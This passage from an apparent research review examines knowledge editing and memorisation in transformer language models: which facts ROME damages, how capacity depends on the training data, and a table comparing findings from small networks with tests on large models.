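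### Which facts an edit damages

*Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) studied which facts ROME disturbs. The researchers trained networks with the GPT-2 design from scratch on graphs with 200 entities and 50 relations. In one graph, links were equally likely between any two entities. In the other, a few entities had many links, as famous people and large countries do in real data. Every entity and relation had five interchangeable names so that they could test rephrasings. The networks learned roughly 99% of the facts.

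Takahashi and colleagues then used ROME to replace one object at a time with a new entity. The table shows how often the network preferred the new answer when they rephrased the relation, and how many neighbouring facts kept their answers.

| Graph | Layers | New answer preferred after rephrasing | Facts kept, same subject | Facts kept, same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even links | 6 | 96% | 57% | 99.96% |
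| Even links | 12 | 61% | 40% | 99.8% |
| Even links | 24 | 45% | 36% | 99.1% |
| A few hubs | 6 | 88% | 48% | 99.9% |
| A few hubs | 12 | 86% | 25% | 99.9% |
| A few hubs | 24 | 93% | 17% | 99.8% |

ROME's formula predicts that other facts about the same subject are at risk, because they share the edited key. A test that used only facts with the same relation would have missed nearly all of this damage. But the formula does not explain why facts with the same subject were damaged so much more than facts with the same relation. In the 24-layer network with hubs, the update changed the edited layer's output only about 25% more for the same-subject facts. The later layers must respond very differently to these two changes.

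In the graph with hubs, edits to highly connected subjects lowered overall accuracy most, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 between a subject's number of links and the drop in accuracy. This is partly because an edit can damage more facts when the subject has more of them, so the correlation doesn't show that each fact about a well-connected subject is more fragile.

In all six networks, facts about the edited subject were more likely to change if their relation resembled the edited one. In five of the six, facts whose answers lay in crowded parts of the network's internal space were also more likely to change, but the sixth showed the reverse, and several of the differences were tiny. Takahashi and colleagues also report that damaged facts had more "distorted" representations, but they measure distortion by how far the output vector moved during the edit. When a fact's answer changes,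 its output vector will usually have moved further, so this finding is nearly circular.

The main result also fits the tests on pretrained models. Li and colleagues found that ROME badly damaged linking facts about an edited subject, while Meng and colleagues found that it did little harm to neighbouring subjects.

### Differences that could break the analogy

Most editing experiments on small networks present every fact equally often, but facts in real text vary in frequency. Allen-Zhu and Li tested an extreme case, in which seven eighths of the training tokens came from biographies too rare to learn. When each useful fact in the remaining eighth was presented 100 times, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. When the other seven eighths repeated the same few biographies instead, capacity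 didn't fall. The space available for a fact therefore depends on the rest of the training data, an effect that experiments with equally frequent facts can't reproduce.

What a network has already learned can also help it memorise rare items. In the 12-layer networks of *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, a sequence ten times rarer needed only about a fifth as many presentations. The networks had become better at memorising by the time they learned the rare sequences. After a switch to entirely new random sequences, the largest one-layer network learned some from a single presentation. A pretrained language model has had far more training, so it may learn a new fact in fewer steps than a small network. However, these experiments did not test how easily an edit to one sequence disturbs the others.

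Another difference is that names in a large model can share tokens. Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest that an edit in a large model could spread between names that end in the same token. Iofinova and Alistarh used a vocabulary in which subjects, relations and objects share no tokens, and they left the effects of sharing to later work.

Real text also states each fact in many ways. This seems to do little harm to capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that new wordings for every presentation gave slightly higher capacity than one fixed biography per person, because the networks wasted less space on memorising sentences. Using forty versions written by a language model lowered capacity only slightly. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports a less favourable result for different formats. Its networks, with 35 million parameters, learned facts about 15,000 people from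 both biographies and question-answer pairs. Each format took up space that the other could have used. The networks answered nearly all the questions, but completed the biographies less accurately than networks that used separate tokens for each format. If part of a fact is stored separately for each format, an edit made through one format may not change what is stored for the other.

Edits may do more damage in deeper networks. In Takahashi and colleagues' experiments, the 24-layer networks kept fewer facts about the edited subject than the six-layer ones. Results from six-layer networks might therefore underestimate this damage in models with dozens of layers. But the deeper networks also had more parameters for the same number of facts, so the difference may not be due to depth alone.

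Those networks also suggest that spare capacity doesn't protect facts about the edited subject. They had far more capacity than such small graphs need, but ROME still destroyed many of those facts. Spare capacity could matter more for unrelated facts, because Iofinova and Alistarh deliberately filled their network almost completely. Training their network on half as many subjects and repeating the edits would test this. Spare capacity certainly affects learning, since the time needed to memorise a dataset in Song and Ye's experiments grew exponentially with the share of capacity it used. Filling half of a network took about 85 times as many passes as filling a tenth.

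It is also unclear how full large models are. Morris and colleagues note that one model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 32 gigabytes and its training text about seven terabytes, so the model can't have memorised most of it. What a model already stores has little effect on how much a LoRA adapter can store. Tan and colleagues found that most adapters stored 2% to 7% more on a frozen network with random weights than on a pretrained one, once training could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs. But an adapter adds its own parameters, whereas ROME and full fine-tuning change weights that other facts already use.

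Finally, chat models are trained further after learning to predict text, while small networks in editing experiments usually aren't. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the examples for a task and compared two common kinds of later training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on the right answers, stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own attempts, stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret and so got no reward. A chat model may therefore contain some facts from its original training and others from supervised fine-tuning, and the two groups may respond differently to edits, just as added facts proved easier to unlearn than original ones.

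### The findings side by side

In the table, "partly" means that large models show the effect but its size or cause remains uncertain.

| Finding | Small-model evidence | Large-model test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows with the number of parameters | About 0.5 to 4 bits per parameter, depending on the count | LoRA on Qwen2.5 stores 2.0–2.5 bits per trained parameter; nobody has measured total knowledge | Partly |
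| MLP layers store more than attention layers | 1.5 times as much with LoRA | Over four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Holds |
| Tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit | Misses the best blocks for fine-tuning | Hardly predicts edit success in GPT-J | Holds |
| Fine-tuning late layers preserves other facts | Last block among the best choices | Late layers do the most harm in Qwen3.5-2B | Fails in one test, on attention layers only |
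| Constructed memories explain how facts are stored | Within three times the size of trained layers | No match yet with the neurons of a pretrained model | Untested |
| Overlapping keys spread an edit to other facts | Exact in a linear memory | Keys overlap in 11 models, but the link to lost facts is unproven | Partly |
| ROME mainly harms facts about the edited subject | 17–57% of them survive | Large losses for linked facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Holds for ROME |
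| Distant edits distort linked facts more | Rings shatter after one edit | Months in Llama and Mamba distort after 36 edits | Partly |
| Long runs of edits erase earlier facts | Gradual fading in a linear memory | Four models score near chance after 5,000 edits | Partly |
| Edits rarely reach implied facts | Almost never in the nested table | Low scores on chains of edited facts | Holds |
| The old information survives an edit | A second relation still reveals it | The old answer returns in most tested edits | Holds for ROME and MEMIT |
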